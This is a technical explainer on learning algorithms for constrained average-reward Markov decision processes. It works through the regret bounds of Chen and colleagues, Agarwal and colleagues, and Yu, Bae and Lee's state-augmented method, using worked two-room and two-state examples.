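After each episode, the agent computes an adjusted reward r − λc for every step, where λ is the current multiplier. To estimate the value V(s) of a state s, it adds up the adjusted rewards over N = 4 · t_mix · log₂ T steps (160 in the example), starting from a visit to s. It then waits at least another N steps before starting a new sum from s, so that one sum has almost no influence on the next. The estimate is the average of these sums.

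On average, V(s) is very close to the bias function at s plus N times the policy's average adjusted reward. The second term is the same for all states, so differences in V show which states are better. For example, if the agent in the two-state model almost always takes action 1 and the multiplier is zero, V is about 98.0 for state 1 and 98.8 for state 2. The difference, 0.77, is the span calculated earlier.

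The agent next looks one step ahead to get a value for each action:

value of a in s = r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + Σ p̂(s,a,s′) V(s′).

The probability of moving from state 1 to state 2 is 0.3 higher under action 1 than under action 0, so action 1's value is higher by 0.3 × 0.77, or about 0.23. An episode of 33,000 steps fits about 100 stretches per state, which leaves a random error of about 0.45 in each average. That error is larger than the difference in value, so one episode may not be enough to tell which action is better.

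The estimates p̂ are also uncertain, so the agent adds a bonus for actions it has rarely taken. The bonus for a state and action shrinks as 1/√(number of visits). An action can also be worth trying because it leads to a state where the agent has little data, so the agent treats the bonuses as rewards and uses UCRL2's extended value iteration to compute how much bonus each action would lead to later.

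The agent then changes its policy slightly by a method called mirror descent. Apart from a lower limit of 1/T on every probability, the rule is

new probability of a in s ∝ old probability × exp(θ × (value + bonus)),

where θ is a small learning rate. With θ = 0.1, two equally likely actions and a difference of 0.23 in value, the better action's probability rises from 50% to 50.6%. Since each update is small, random errors in the values largely average out over many episodes.

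Chen and colleagues adapted this scheme from MDP-OOMD, a 2020 algorithm by Chen-Yu Wei and others for problems without constraints. MDP-OOMD estimates an action's value by dividing observed sums by the probability of taking that action. This estimate can be huge when the probability is tiny, but MDP-OOMD has a more stable update rule that can handle it. Chen and colleagues could not use that rule because their proof requires good learning over every stretch of the run, which the rule is not known to guarantee. Instead, they use p̂ to look one step ahead, which keeps the estimates within a fixed range.

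Finally, the agent updates the multiplier. It measures its average cost over the episode, leaving out the first N steps, when the previous policy still affects where it is. It keeps a running total Λ, which changes after each episode by

average cost + ε − τ,

where ε is a small slack. The total can't fall below zero or rise above a cap, Λ_max. The multiplier is λ = Λ/η, where the scaling factor η grows roughly as √T. If the cost is above τ − ε, the multiplier rises and the agent pays more attention to cost. The cap on λ is 40/m, or 40 times the bound of 1/m on the true multiplier.

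### Why small updates avoid the span problem

UCRL-CMDP computes a whole policy from an estimated model, and under cost constraints the span in that model can be very large. Chen and colleagues use the estimated model for only one step of each value estimate and take the rest from what the agent experienced. An error in p̂ is therefore multiplied by at most the size of V, which can't exceed N times the largest adjusted reward. The bonus covers this error. The agent also uses a model to compute the bonus, but that problem is unconstrained, so the difficulty with thresholds does not arise.

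The proof compares policies under the true dynamics. For any policy π and the current policy π_k,

average of π − average of π_k = Σ_s μ_π(s) Σ_a (π(a|s) − π_k(a|s)) · q_k(s,a),

where μ_π(s) is the share of time π spends in s, and q_k(s,a) is the value of taking a once and then following π_k. In the two-state model, let π be the optimal policy and let π_k always take action 0, with no penalty on cost. The optimal policy spends 45% of its time in state 1 and takes action 1 there 37% of the time. Under π_k, state 2 is worth 1 more than state 1, so action 1 is worth 0.3 more than action 0. The formula gives 0.45 × 0.37 × 0.3 = 0.05, which is the difference between the average rewards of 0.55 and 0.5.

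This formula splits the problem into one small learning problem per state. In each state, the agent needs only to favour actions with high values under its current policy. Mirror descent does this with a total loss of order √K over K episodes. The values q_k belong to the true model, where ergodicity limits their span to a multiple of the mixing time for every policy. A slow chain has both a large span and a long mixing time. For example, when the agent crosses between the two rooms with probability 0.01, the span is 50 and the mixing time is 69.

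Small updates also limit the regret added each time the policy changes. The number of episodes grows almost in proportion to T, because H grows only as (log₂ T)². If each policy change added a fixed amount of regret, as in the proof for UCRL-CMDP, the total would be nearly linear in T. Chen and colleagues show that the amount depends on how much the policy's bias function changes, and this change is smaller in longer runs. In a run of 10,000 episodes, for instance, an update can change the probability of an action by at most about 18% of its previous value. The added regret per episode shrinks as 1/√K, so the total over K episodes is of order √K.

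The method depends on ergodicity because the agent needs fresh value estimates for every state in every episode. If a policy could stay in some states and never visit the others, the agent would get no estimates for the states it missed.

### How the slack cancels the cost regret

With probability at least 1 − 16δ, the algorithm satisfies both of these bounds:

reward regret = Õ( (t_mix² t_hit / m) · (√(S³AT) + √(S t_mix t_hit T) + S²A t_mix t_hit) + t_mix t_hit / m² )

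cost regret = Õ( (t_mix⁴ t_hit² S³A + t_mix⁵ t_hit³ S) / m² + t_mix³ t_hit² S²A / m ).

The second bound does not contain T. To see why, suppose the running total Λ never reaches its cap. Each episode then raises Λ by at least the average cost + ε − τ. Since Λ starts at zero and ends below Λ_max, adding up K episodes gives

Σ (average cost − τ) ≤ Λ_max − Kε.

Each episode has H steps, so the total cost above the threshold is at most H · (Λ_max − Kε), plus random fluctuations that are much smaller than H · Λ_max. Without the slack ε, this bound would be of order √T. Chen and colleagues set ε to 3Λ_max/K, which makes the bound −2H · Λ_max plus the fluctuations, so the cost regret is at most zero.

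The slack also reduces the reward, because the agent aims for a stricter threshold than it has to meet. The total loss is at most εT/m, by the earlier argument about mixing two policies. Since ε shrinks roughly as 1/√T, this loss is of order √T, the same as the rest of the reward regret.

The argument fails if Λ reaches its cap, since the agent would then stop recording its excess costs. Chen and colleagues prove that this is very unlikely. While the multiplier is high, an agent that learns well will move towards low-cost actions, and Λ will fall again. The agent therefore has to learn well during those episodes, not just over the whole run. The lower limit of 1/T on every probability helps because it lets the agent return reasonably quickly to a low-cost action it has nearly abandoned.

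### How large is the constant?

The slack ε has to be smaller than the margin m, because otherwise there may be no policy that meets the lowered threshold. Chen and colleagues therefore limit ε to m/2. In short runs, 3Λ_max/K is larger than this limit, so the slack is too small to cancel the other terms, and they use the trivial bound of T on the cost regret instead. The constant in the theorem is the run length at which the slack becomes large enough to cancel those terms.

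Consider a modest problem with 10 states, 2 actions, a mixing time of 10, a hitting time of 20 and a margin of 0.1. Leaving out logarithms and numerical factors, the terms of the cost bound are:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| t_mix⁴ t_hit² S³A / m² | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| t_mix⁵ t_hit³ S / m² | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| t_mix³ t_hit² S²A / m | 8 × 10⁸ |
| Total | about 1.6 × 10¹² |

An agent that takes a thousand steps per second would need about 51 years to take that many. Until then, the bound on its cost regret is higher than any cost it could incur. The bound on the reward regret is about 1.8 million × √T, which falls below T only after about 3 × 10¹² steps. Even in the two-state model, the cost bound is about 1.15 million, and an agent that always takes action 1 there would need 17.6 million steps to exceed it.

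The omitted factors make this much worse. With Chen and colleagues' printed parameters and δ = 0.01, the slack in the modest problem stays at its limit of m/2 until T is about 10⁵⁰. In any realistic run, the agent would therefore aim for a threshold 0.05 below the real one, and the bound on its reward regret would grow linearly with T. A run of a million steps would end during the first episode, which would take about 1.27 million steps.

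A designer could use shorter episodes and a smaller slack, and the algorithm might well learn much faster than the proof suggests, but the theorem would no longer apply. The theorem shows that √T reward regret and bounded cost regret are possible in ergodic models, without giving a useful safety limit for an agent in practice.

The agent also has to know the mixing time, and more recent work still has this requirement. In *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*, Xu, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) study policies with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. They prove that the shortfall in reward and the constraint violation shrink as 1/√T if the learner knows the mixing time.

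### The dispute over planning with a model

Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal announced √T bounds for this problem before Chen and colleagues did, in two papers posted in 2021. *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations* plans with an optimistic model and lowers the thresholds by an amount that shrinks over time. The other paper, later renamed *Regret Guarantees for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Long-Term Average Constraints*, plans with a model drawn at random from those that fit the data. Both originally used the diameter D as a bound on the span, the error that Chen and colleagues found.

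In a footnote to the revised paper on the optimistic algorithm, Agarwal and colleagues thank Chen and colleagues for finding the mistake. The 2022 revisions of both papers replace D with T_M, the longest expected travel time under any policy.

The new proof fixes the policy π that the agent has computed and picks, among all plausible models, the one in which π has the highest average reward. The thresholds don't affect this choice, because they only affected which policy the agent computed. UCRL2's argument about the span therefore works again, except that the agent has to keep following π, whereas in UCRL2 it can take the fastest route to a better state.

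Suppose state s′ were worth over T_M more than state s in the chosen model. The true model is also plausible, and in it π leads from s to s′ within T_M steps on average, losing at most 1 per step. Using the true transition probabilities until the agent reaches s′ would then give s a higher value than it has in the chosen model. But the chosen model is already the most favourable one, so this is impossible, and the span is at most T_M. (Strictly, several models may give π the same highest average, and the proof has to pick one that is also the most favourable from every starting state. Such a model always exists.)

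In the two-room example, the span is 50 and D is only 1, but the policy takes 100 steps on average to cross, so a bound based on its own travel time holds.

For costs, both papers mostly say that the proof is similar. The argument carries over, but it needs a different comparison model, the plausible one in which π has the lowest average cost. The agent's planning model gives π at least this cost, so the true cost exceeds the planned cost by no more than it exceeds the lowest cost, and the proof bounds this second gap. With several costs, each may need its own comparison model.

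Chen and colleagues' objection to the span bound therefore no longer applies to the revised proofs, but the corrected results cover fewer models. Unlike D, T_M is infinite whenever some policy can stay in one room. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2021 versions also covered weakly communicating models. The 2024 monograph by Aggarwal and colleagues presents both model-based algorithms for ergodic models only. For weakly communicating models, it presents a different algorithm by Chen and colleagues, with regret of order T^(2/3).

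| Algorithm for ergodic models | Reward regret | Cost regret | Bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, small policy updates | √T | constant | With high probability |
| Agarwal and colleagues, optimistic model | √T | constant | With high probability |
| Agarwal and colleagues, sampled model | √T | √T | On average over a prior |

The corrected bound for the optimistic algorithm is also much smaller than that of Chen and colleagues. Without logarithms and numerical factors, its main term is T_M · S · √(AT)/m. If T_M is 20 in the modest problem, this is about 2,800 × √T instead of 1.8 million × √T, and it falls below T after 8 million steps instead of 3 × 10¹². With logarithms, the theorem's condition on the margin requires a run of about 150 million steps. The corresponding condition for the sampling algorithm requires about 5 × 10²⁰ steps. Choosing the slack requires knowing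 T_M, just as Chen and colleagues' method requires knowing the mixing and hitting times.

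## What becomes harder when a policy can stay in one part of the environment?

The √T algorithms for ergodic models depend on the agent returning to every state, whatever policy it follows. In a weakly communicating model, a policy can keep the agent in one part of the environment forever. Chen and colleagues also note that no single number bounds the spans of all stationary policies in such a model, so their ergodic algorithm does not work here. The target of learning also changes, because there may be no best stationary policy.

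### A best policy that does not exist

Yu and colleagues show this with an example that fits the two rooms joined by an open door. The agent starts in the left room. Staying there has a cost of 0, and every other action, including crossing in either direction, has a cost of 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in which it stays in the right room, and 0 otherwise. The threshold on the average cost is 0.5.

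The agent therefore has to spend at least half its steps staying in the left room. Only staying in the right room earns reward, so the agent's average reward is at most 0.5 minus the share of steps it spends crossing. A stationary policy that uses both rooms in the long run has to keep crossing, so it earns less than 0.5. A policy that settles in the left room earns nothing, and one that settles in the right room has an average cost of 1.

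But the agent can get as close to 0.5 as it likes. Suppose it leaves the left room with probability ε per step and the right room with probability ε/(1 − 2ε). It then meets the threshold exactly, and its average reward is 0.5 − ε/(1 − ε):

| ε | Average reward | Span of the bias function for reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.389 | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.490 | 49 |
| 0.001 | 0.499 | 499 |

A smaller positive ε is always better, but with ε = 0 the agent never leaves the left room and earns nothing. Likewise, for every threshold τ strictly between 0 and 1, the agent can approach an average reward of τ but can't reach it. This happens because the agent has to divide its time between two places and loses something whenever it travels. In the earlier two-room example, crossing lost nothing, so every positive crossing probability was optimal.

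An agent with a memory can reach an average cost of 0.5. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies*, describe a policy that stays for one step in one room, two in the other, three in the first, and so on. The agent crosses about 1,400 times in a million steps, and the share of steps it spends crossing falls towards zero over time. The agent could instead toss a fair coin before the first step and stay in one room forever. Its average cost would then be 0.5 over many runs, but either 0 or 1 in any single run.

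### The missing edge

The linear program shows where the best policy went. Let x be the share of steps in which the agent stays in the left room, y the share in which it stays in the right room, and z the share in which it crosses from left to right. The flow balance requires equally many crossings in the other direction, so x + y + 2z = 1. With x, y and z all non-negative, the solutions form a triangle with these corners:

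| Corner | Policy | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | Stay in the left room | 0 | 0 |
| y = 1 | Go to the right room and stay there | 1 | 1 |
| z = 0.5 | Cross at every step | 0 | 1 |

If x, y and z are all positive, the stationary policy that leaves the left room with probability z/(x + z) and the right room with probability z/(y + z) produces exactly these shares. Stationary policies can also produce every point on the two edges that meet at the third corner. On the remaining edge, z is zero, and an agent that never crosses in the long run spends all its time in one room. A stationary policy can therefore produce the two ends of this edge but nothing in between. The best solution under the threshold, x = y = 0.5, is in the middle of that edge.

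The usual way of turning a solution into a policy fails here, even if the agent knows the dynamics exactly. The agent would stay in its current room with probability 1. In the left room it would earn nothing, and in the right room it would exceed the cost limit by 0.5 at every step.

The linear program still gives the right value of r*. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that in a weakly communicating model, policies with memory can reach every solution of the flow balance and normalisation equations from any starting state. For each solution, they construct a policy whose actual shares of time converge to it, and the probability of being more than a given distance away after t steps falls exponentially with t. No policy can do better than these solutions, because the probability of ending up more than a given distance outside the set of solutions also falls exponentially. Yu and colleagues add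 that the best average reward with memory equals the least upper bound over stationary policies, which is 0.5 in the example.

Learning proofs still compare the agent with one stationary policy and use the span of its bias functions. As the table for ε shows, this span grows without limit as the policies in the example improve. Chen and colleagues took the existence of an optimal stationary policy from a theorem in Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes, but the example shows that such a policy need not exist under cost constraints. Both Yu and colleagues and Yu, Bae and Lee therefore assume that one exists, and also that its average reward and cost are the same from every starting state.

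### Why strong duality survives

In unichain models, stationary policies can produce every solution of the linear program, so strong duality between the constrained and the penalised problem follows from linear programming theory. In the two-room example, no stationary policy produces the average of "always left" and "always right", so the set of occupation measures is not convex and the standard argument does not apply. Yu and colleagues prove that strong duality still holds in every weakly communicating model where some policy meets the threshold. They show that stationary policies can produce the interior and the corners of the polytope (the many-sided shape formed by the solutions), so the missing points all lie on its boundary.

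A point in the interior gives a positive share to every action that any solution uses. The corresponding policy therefore takes every route that connects the long-run states, so it has a single recurrent class and only one possible long-run distribution, which must be the one from which the policy was derived. In the example, this happens when both crossing probabilities are positive.

The proof picks a reward function that makes a given corner the only optimal solution. Without constraints, some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal, so its occupation measure must be that corner.

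The linear program's best solution may be a missing point, but we can draw a line segment from it to any interior point whose cost is below the threshold. Every point on this segment except the best solution itself lies in the interior and meets the threshold. Stationary policies can achieve these points, which come arbitrarily close to the best solution, so the constrained problem and the linear program have the same value.

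The threshold may be the lowest average cost that any policy can have, so that no interior point lies below it. In that case, the solutions that meet the threshold form a face of the polytope, such as an edge or a single corner. The linear program has a best solution at a corner of that face, which is also a corner of the whole polytope, so a stationary policy attains it.

With a fixed multiplier and no threshold, the agent maximises a linear function over the polytope. This function always has a maximum at a corner, so the missing points make no difference either. Ordinary linear programming duality then connects the two problems.

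In the two-room example, the multiplier is 1. The adjusted reward r − (c − 0.5) is 0.5 for staying in either room and −0.5 for crossing. The best average is 0.5, equal to r*, and the agent attains it by staying in its current room. The penalised problem therefore has a best stationary policy, although the constrained problem has none. Yu and colleagues use the theorem to obtain the lower bound on reward regret described earlier and to analyse a learning algorithm for models whose rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features.

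### One-way doors

The proof needs a policy that connects all the long-run states, and a general multichain model may not have one. Yu and colleagues say it is unclear whether strong duality over stationary policies holds in such models. It can fail when the environment has a one-way door. Suppose the agent starts in the left room and can move to the right room but not back. Each step has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 in the right room, and both are 0 in the left room. The average cost must not exceed 0.5.

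A stationary policy either stays in the left room forever, with an average reward and cost of 0, or eventually leaves, with an average reward and cost of 1. Only a policy that stays meets the cost threshold, so the best constrained reward is 0. In the penalised problem with multiplier λ, staying gives 0.5λ and leaving gives 1 − 0.5λ. The larger value is at least 0.5 for every λ, so the optimal values of the two problems differ by at least 0.5.

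A coin toss before the first step would again give 0.5 on average over runs. *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* uses a more general version of this idea, in which the agent follows one stationary policy and switches to a second at a random time. But with a one-way door, the agent still ends up in one room in every run.

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the only optimal policy of a constrained multichain model may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from the state the agent has reached. In the example, an agent whose coin came up "left" earns nothing forever, while an agent starting afresh in the left room would toss again. If the limit has to hold in every run, this problem disappears and the agent stays in the left room.

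### Planning in blocks

For weakly communicating models, Chen and colleagues divide the T steps into K blocks of H steps and plan each block as a finite problem. The agent maximises total reward over the block while limiting total cost. Its choice of action may depend on the step as well as the state. The environment does not reset, so each block starts in the state where the last one ended.

This finite-horizon approximation is accurate because a stationary policy's total over a block is close to H times its average. If g is the average reward and h the bias function, adding up the equation for h over the block gives

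expected total reward from s = H·g + h(s) − the expected value of h after H steps.

The last two terms differ by at most the span. In the original two-state model, an agent that always takes action 1 collects an average total of 5.68 over ten steps from state 1 and 6.45 from state 2. Ten times the long-run average is 6.15, and the span is 0.77.

The same calculation applies to costs. Depending on the state in which a block starts, an optimal policy's expected cost over the block can exceed H·τ by up to the span of its bias function for cost. Chen and colleagues therefore allow each plan a total cost of H·τ plus this span, so that the optimal policy always satisfies the limit. The learner has to know the span or an upper bound on it.

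A loose bound on the span can be harmful. With two states, two actions and a million steps, Algorithm 3, the paper's first algorithm for this setting, uses blocks of 50 steps. For a threshold of 0.55, the optimal policy's span is 0.9, so with an exact bound the agent may plan for a cost of 28.4 per block instead of 27.5. This alone permits an excess cost of 18,000 over the run. If the designer set the bound to 4, the agent could plan for a cost of 31.5 per block. Always taking action 1 costs at most about 31.1 per block, so the limit would have no effect.

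Planning in blocks also handles the example without a best stationary policy. The agent can stay in one room for about half the block, cross once, and spend the rest in the other room. It meets the cost limit exactly and loses only 1 in reward per block. The general proof doesn't use this strategy and requires an optimal stationary policy. Algorithm 3's bound would be of order T^(5/6) if applied to the near-optimal policies in the table, even with the best choice of ε, because their spans are large.

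### Where T^(2/3) comes from this time

Algorithm 3 considers every plausible model and chooses the plan with the highest reward in any of them. This planning problem is a linear program whose variables are the probabilities of being in state s at step h of the block, taking action a and moving to s′. Chen and colleagues let the agent assume different transition probabilities at different steps of the block, although the real ones never change. Requiring the same probabilities at every step would make the problem nonconvex.

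The program has S²AH unknowns. For a grid with 16 states and 4 actions and a run of a million steps, H is 10 steps, so the agent has to solve 100,000 programs with about 10,000 unknowns each. Ten steps are also barely enough to cross the four-by-four grid.

Part of the regret shrinks as blocks get longer. In each block, the comparison with the long-run average is off by at most the span, so the total error over T/H blocks is at most T/H times the span.

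Longer blocks increase the regret from errors in the model, because the expected reward for the rest of a block can vary between states by as much as the block length H. Multiplying UCRL2's error term S·√(AT) by H and choosing H to balance the result against T/H would give a regret of order T^(3/4).

Chen and colleagues get a better rate by using variances. Their confidence set has narrower margins for unlikely transitions. Apart from a smaller correction, the margin for a probability near 0.01 is about a seventh of the margin for one near 0.5. The error therefore depends on the variance of the remaining reward at each step. Within a block, these variances together are at most of order H², because they are part of the variance of the block's total reward, which lies between 0 and H. Over all K blocks they add up to order K·H² = H·T, whereas allowing H² at every step would give H²·T. The model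 errors then contribute about √(S²A·H·T).

Random variation in the rewards adds another √(HT). Leaving out S, A and the span, the best block length satisfies

T/H = √(HT), which gives H = T^(1/3) and a regret of order T^(2/3).

These are the same exponents as for UCRL-CMDP, where longer episodes would have improved the bound on the expected regret because the troublesome term had a mean of zero. Here, only the random variation in rewards has a mean of zero. The model errors do not cancel, because the agent picks the plan that looks best and so tends to pick plans whose value the model overestimates.

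With S and A included, H is (T/(S²A))^(1/3). With probability at least 1 − 10δ, Algorithm 3 satisfies

reward regret = Õ((1 + span for reward)·(S²A)^(1/3)·T^(2/3)),

and the same bound holds for the cost regret with the span for cost.

### Limiting the span

The weakness of this analysis is that the planned values may vary by as much as H between states. The optimal policy's values never vary that much, because at every step of a block its expected remaining reward is within one span of the long-run average reward times the number of steps left. At any given step, its values in two states therefore differ by at most twice the span, however long the block is.

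Algorithm 4 adds this property as a constraint. At every step, the planned values for reward may differ between states by at most twice the optimal policy's span for reward, and the planned values for cost by at most twice its span for cost. The optimal policy still satisfies the constraint if the true model is plausible, so planning remains optimistic. To apply the constraint, the learner must know both spans.

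The effect of a model error is now proportional to the span instead of H, so blocks can be much longer. The model errors add up to about S·√(AT) times the span, plus a term of order S²A·H times the span for poorly known state-action pairs. With H = √(T/(S²A)), the loss from the block ends and both model-error terms are of order S·√(AT) times the span. With probability at least 1 − 6δ, the reward regret and the cost regret are both of this order, each with its own span. UCRL2's bound has the same form, with the diameter in place of the span.

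For the two-state model with a threshold of 0.55 and a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the two algorithms compare as follows:

| | Algorithm 3 | Algorithm 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per block | 50 | 354 |
| Number of blocks | 20,000 | 2,828 |
| Bound on each regret | 38,000 | 5,400 |
| Planning problem | Linear program | Nonconvex |

The new constraints make planning nonconvex because a state's value is an average over the occasions when the agent is there. Consider the last step of a block, and suppose each of two rooms has one action with reward 1 and another with reward 0. Under plan A, the agent is in the left room with probability 0.9 and takes the rewarding action in either room. Under plan B, the agent is in the left room with probability 0.1 and takes the unrewarding action in either room. Both rooms have value 1 under plan A and value 0 under plan B, so the span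 is zero under each plan.

Averaging the two plans' occupation measures gives a third plan. Plan A accounts for 90% of the time the agent spends in the left room at this step, so the value there is 0.9. It accounts for only 10% of the time in the right room, so the value there is 0.1. The average plan therefore has a span of 0.8, although both original plans had a span of zero. It would break any span limit below 0.8, even though both original plans meet it. This could not happen in a linear program, where the average of two feasible plans is always feasible.

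Yu, Bae and Lee report that no efficient method is known for solving this nonconvex problem, though nonconvexity alone does not prove that it is hard. For a similar problem without cost limits, Yu and colleagues credit Fruit and others with an efficient algorithm from 2018 that limits the span. Chen and colleagues left the constrained case open, and Yu, Bae and Lee later achieved √T bounds efficiently by adding past costs to the state.

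## How does adding past costs to the state give √T regret efficiently?

When there is no cost limit, an agent can plan a block of steps quickly by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state. A cost limit rules this out, because how much cost the agent can still incur depends on how much it has already incurred. Replacing the limit with a multiplier, a penalty per unit of cost, makes backward planning possible again, but in weakly communicating models this method has only achieved regret of order T^(2/3). In September 2026, Yu, Bae and Lee reached √T with an efficient algorithm by adding the agent's past costs above the limit to its state.

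### Why a moving multiplier stalls

The method of Yu and colleagues divides the run into K blocks of H steps. In each block, the agent plans for the reward r − λ(c − τ) with the multiplier λ fixed. After the block, it adds η times the excess cost (the cost incurred minus H·τ) to λ and clips the result to between 0 and 2/m, where m is the margin of a strictly feasible policy.

For every λ in that range, the bound on the reward regret plus λ times the cost regret contains the terms

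λ²/(2η) + ηKH²/2.

The first term reflects the time the multiplier needs to climb from zero, which is long if the step size η is small. The second reflects overshooting, since a block's excess cost can be as large as H and a single update can then move the multiplier by ηH. With the best η, the two terms add up to λ·H·√K = λ·√(HT). Planning in blocks also adds an error of about T/H times the span. Leaving out constants, √(HT) and T/H are both 10,000 for a run of a million steps with blocks of 100. Blocks of 1,000 steps lower T/H to 1,000 but raise √(HT) to about 32,000. The best balance is H = T^(1/3), which gives a bound of order T^(2/3).

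The multiplier's slow climb adds excess cost even if the agent knows the dynamics. In the two-state model with a threshold of 0.55, the correct multiplier is 1 and the margin is 0.05. For a million steps, the step size from Yu and colleagues is 0.004. The agent always takes action 1 until the multiplier reaches 1, so it accumulates an excess cost of 1/0.004 = 250. This excess grows as T^(2/3).

Updating the multiplier more often creates a different problem, because each change alters the reward the agent plans for. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2025) gives a fast algorithm for problems without constraints, but its proof relies on state values changing little from one plan to the next. If the multiplier changes by d, the reward at every remaining step can change by up to d, so the values can change by up to H·d. Yu,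 Bae and Lee cite this as the obstacle to adding a multiplier to that algorithm.

This does not prove that multipliers cannot work. Chen and colleagues' algorithm for ergodic models also updates a multiplier once per episode, but its episode length H grows only as (log T)², so √(HT) stays close to √T. Such short episodes are enough only because every policy in an ergodic model soon returns to every state.

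### Turning overspending into a state

Yu, Bae and Lee let the agent keep a running total z of its excess cost. The total starts at zero, changes by c − τ at every step and carries over from block to block. The agent rounds it to a multiple of 1/√T, so that it takes finitely many values. A state of the new problem is a pair (s, z), and the reward for moving from total z to total z′ is

r(s,a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

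where Φ is a penalty function with Φ(0) = 0. The agent pays for each increase in the penalty and gets the money back if it later reduces its total. When we add up the rewards of a whole run, each intermediate penalty appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the last one remains:

sum of the new rewards = sum of the original rewards − Φ(final total).

The new problem has no constraint, and its reward function is fixed. The agent knows the costs and the threshold, so it doesn't have to learn how the total changes. It only has to learn the original transition probabilities, and each visit to a state-action pair provides data about them, whatever the total was at the time.

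For Φ, Yu, Bae and Lee use a one-sided version of the Huber function, which statisticians use to limit the influence of outliers:

| Running total | Penalty Φ(z) |
|---|---|
| z ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 0 < z ≤ W | Λz²/(2W) |
| z > W | Λ(z − W/2) |

The width W is √T and the maximum slope Λ is 2/m. With T = 10,000 and a margin of 0.1, W is 100 and Λ is 20:

| Running total | Penalty | Slope (reward lost per further unit of cost) |
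|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 250 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 200 | 3,000 | 20 |

The slope acts as the multiplier. It can change at every step, and the agent plans for these changes. In the two-state model with a million steps, W is 1,000 and Λ is 40, so the slope reaches the correct multiplier of 1 at a total of 25. An agent that knows the dynamics would steer its total towards 25 by the end of each block, using action 1 to raise it and action 0 to lower it. This produces the right mixture of the two actions without random choices. The agent's excess cost stays near 25, compared with 250 for the moving multiplier, and grows only as √T.

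The quadratic and linear parts of the Huber function are both necessary. In the table's example, if the penalty stayed quadratic, its slope at a total of 5,000 would be 1,000, so a single step could change the reward by about 1,000. With the Huber function, a single step changes the penalty by at most about 20.

A straight line with a corner at zero would also have a bounded slope, but it would penalize the agent for random variation in cost. Suppose an agent starts a block with a total of zero and follows a policy that exactly meets the threshold, and the block's cost has a standard deviation of 10. With a corner and a slope of 20, the expected penalty at the end of the block is about 80. With the Huber function, which curves gently, it is below 10. With a corner, the expected penalty per block would grow as √H, and the same proof would give a regret bound of T^(3/4) at best.

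Yu, Bae and Lee report that they used generative AI tools to get the state augmentation with the Huber function right, but devised the proofs and the reward based on penalty differences on their own.

### Planning with clipped values

The algorithm SA-CVI-UCB (State-Augmented Clipped Value Iteration with Upper Confidence Bound) divides a run of T steps into √T blocks of √T steps each, so a run of 10,000 steps has 100 blocks of 100.

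Before each block, the agent estimates the transition probabilities p̂ from all its past visits. It sets the value of every pair (s, z) after the last step to zero and works backwards. At each step it computes, for every state, action and total,

value of a in (s, z) = new reward + Σ p̂(s,a,s′)·V(s′, z′) + β/√N(s,a),

where V is the value it has already computed for the following step and N(s,a) is the number of visits (or 1 if there are none). The last term is a bonus for uncertainty, as in other optimistic algorithms. The value of (s, z) is that of its best action.

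The agent then clips the values. For each total z, it finds the lowest value among the states and lowers any value more than 2C above it to exactly 2C above it. For example, if the lowest value is 50 and 2C is 8, a value of 70 becomes 58. C is a fixed number computed from the spans of the optimal policy and the slope Λ.

During the block, the agent takes the action with the highest value for its current state, total and step. It updates the total as it goes and the estimates p̂ when the block ends.

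*Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs via Approximation by Discounted-Reward MDPs* (Hong, Chae and colleagues, 2024) introduced value clipping for problems without constraints. Without clipping, state values in its algorithm could differ by as much as √T. The effect of model errors would grow in proportion, turning a bound of order √T into one of order T.

Clipping is safe if the optimal policy's values differ by at most 2C between states with the same total. The unclipped values are optimistic, so the lowest of them is at least as high as the optimal policy's lowest value. Adding 2C to the lowest unclipped value therefore gives a ceiling that no value of the optimal policy exceeds.

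Algorithm 4 of Chen and colleagues uses the same fact about the optimal policy but imposes it as a constraint on the whole plan, which makes planning nonconvex. Clipping only requires taking a minimum after each backward step.

### The proof in three steps

The proof first compares the agent with the optimal stationary policy of the original problem, which ignores the total of past costs. That policy's average cost is at most τ, so the expected total can rise over a block by no more than the policy's span for cost. Random variation raises the expected penalty further, by at most about the curvature Λ/W times the variance of the block's cost. This variance grows in proportion to H, and H and W are both √T, so the increase does not grow with T. The optimal policy therefore earns at least H·r* − C in each block of the new problem, whatever the total at the start. Because the agent's values are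 optimistic, it falls short of this policy only because of the bonuses and chance, and these losses add up to order √T over the run.

The next step returns to the original problem. Because the penalties telescope, and the √T blocks lose at most C each,

reward regret + Φ(final total) ≤ B,

where B is of order √T. The penalty is never negative, so B also bounds the reward regret.

An agent that exceeds the cost budget gains at most λ* per unit of excess cost, plus a term of order √T. Yu, Bae and Lee use this to bound the cost regret. Since λ* is at most 1/m and the penalty's slope rises to 2/m, the penalty eventually outweighs the gain.

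In the example with a margin of 0.1, each unit of excess cost can earn at most 10 in reward. A total of 50 could earn 500 for a penalty of only 250. At 100 the gain and the penalty are both 1,000, and at 200 the gain is at most 2,000 against a penalty of 3,000. In general,

final total ≤ m × (B + a term of order √T) + √T.

Rounding makes the total differ from the true cost regret by at most √T/2, so the cost regret is also of order √T.

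### What the theorem guarantees

With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the algorithm satisfies

reward regret = Õ((span_r + (span_c + span_c² + 1)/m) · S²A·√T)

cost regret = Õ((span_r + span_c + span_c² + 1) · S²A·√T + span_λ·√T).

Here span_r and span_c are the spans of the optimal policy's bias functions for reward and cost, and span_λ is the span of the optimal bias function for the reward r − λ*(c − τ). The printed cost bound leaves out the 1, but the bound can't be right without it, because in a model with a single state all the spans are zero and the agent's total can still settle at a positive level of order √T.

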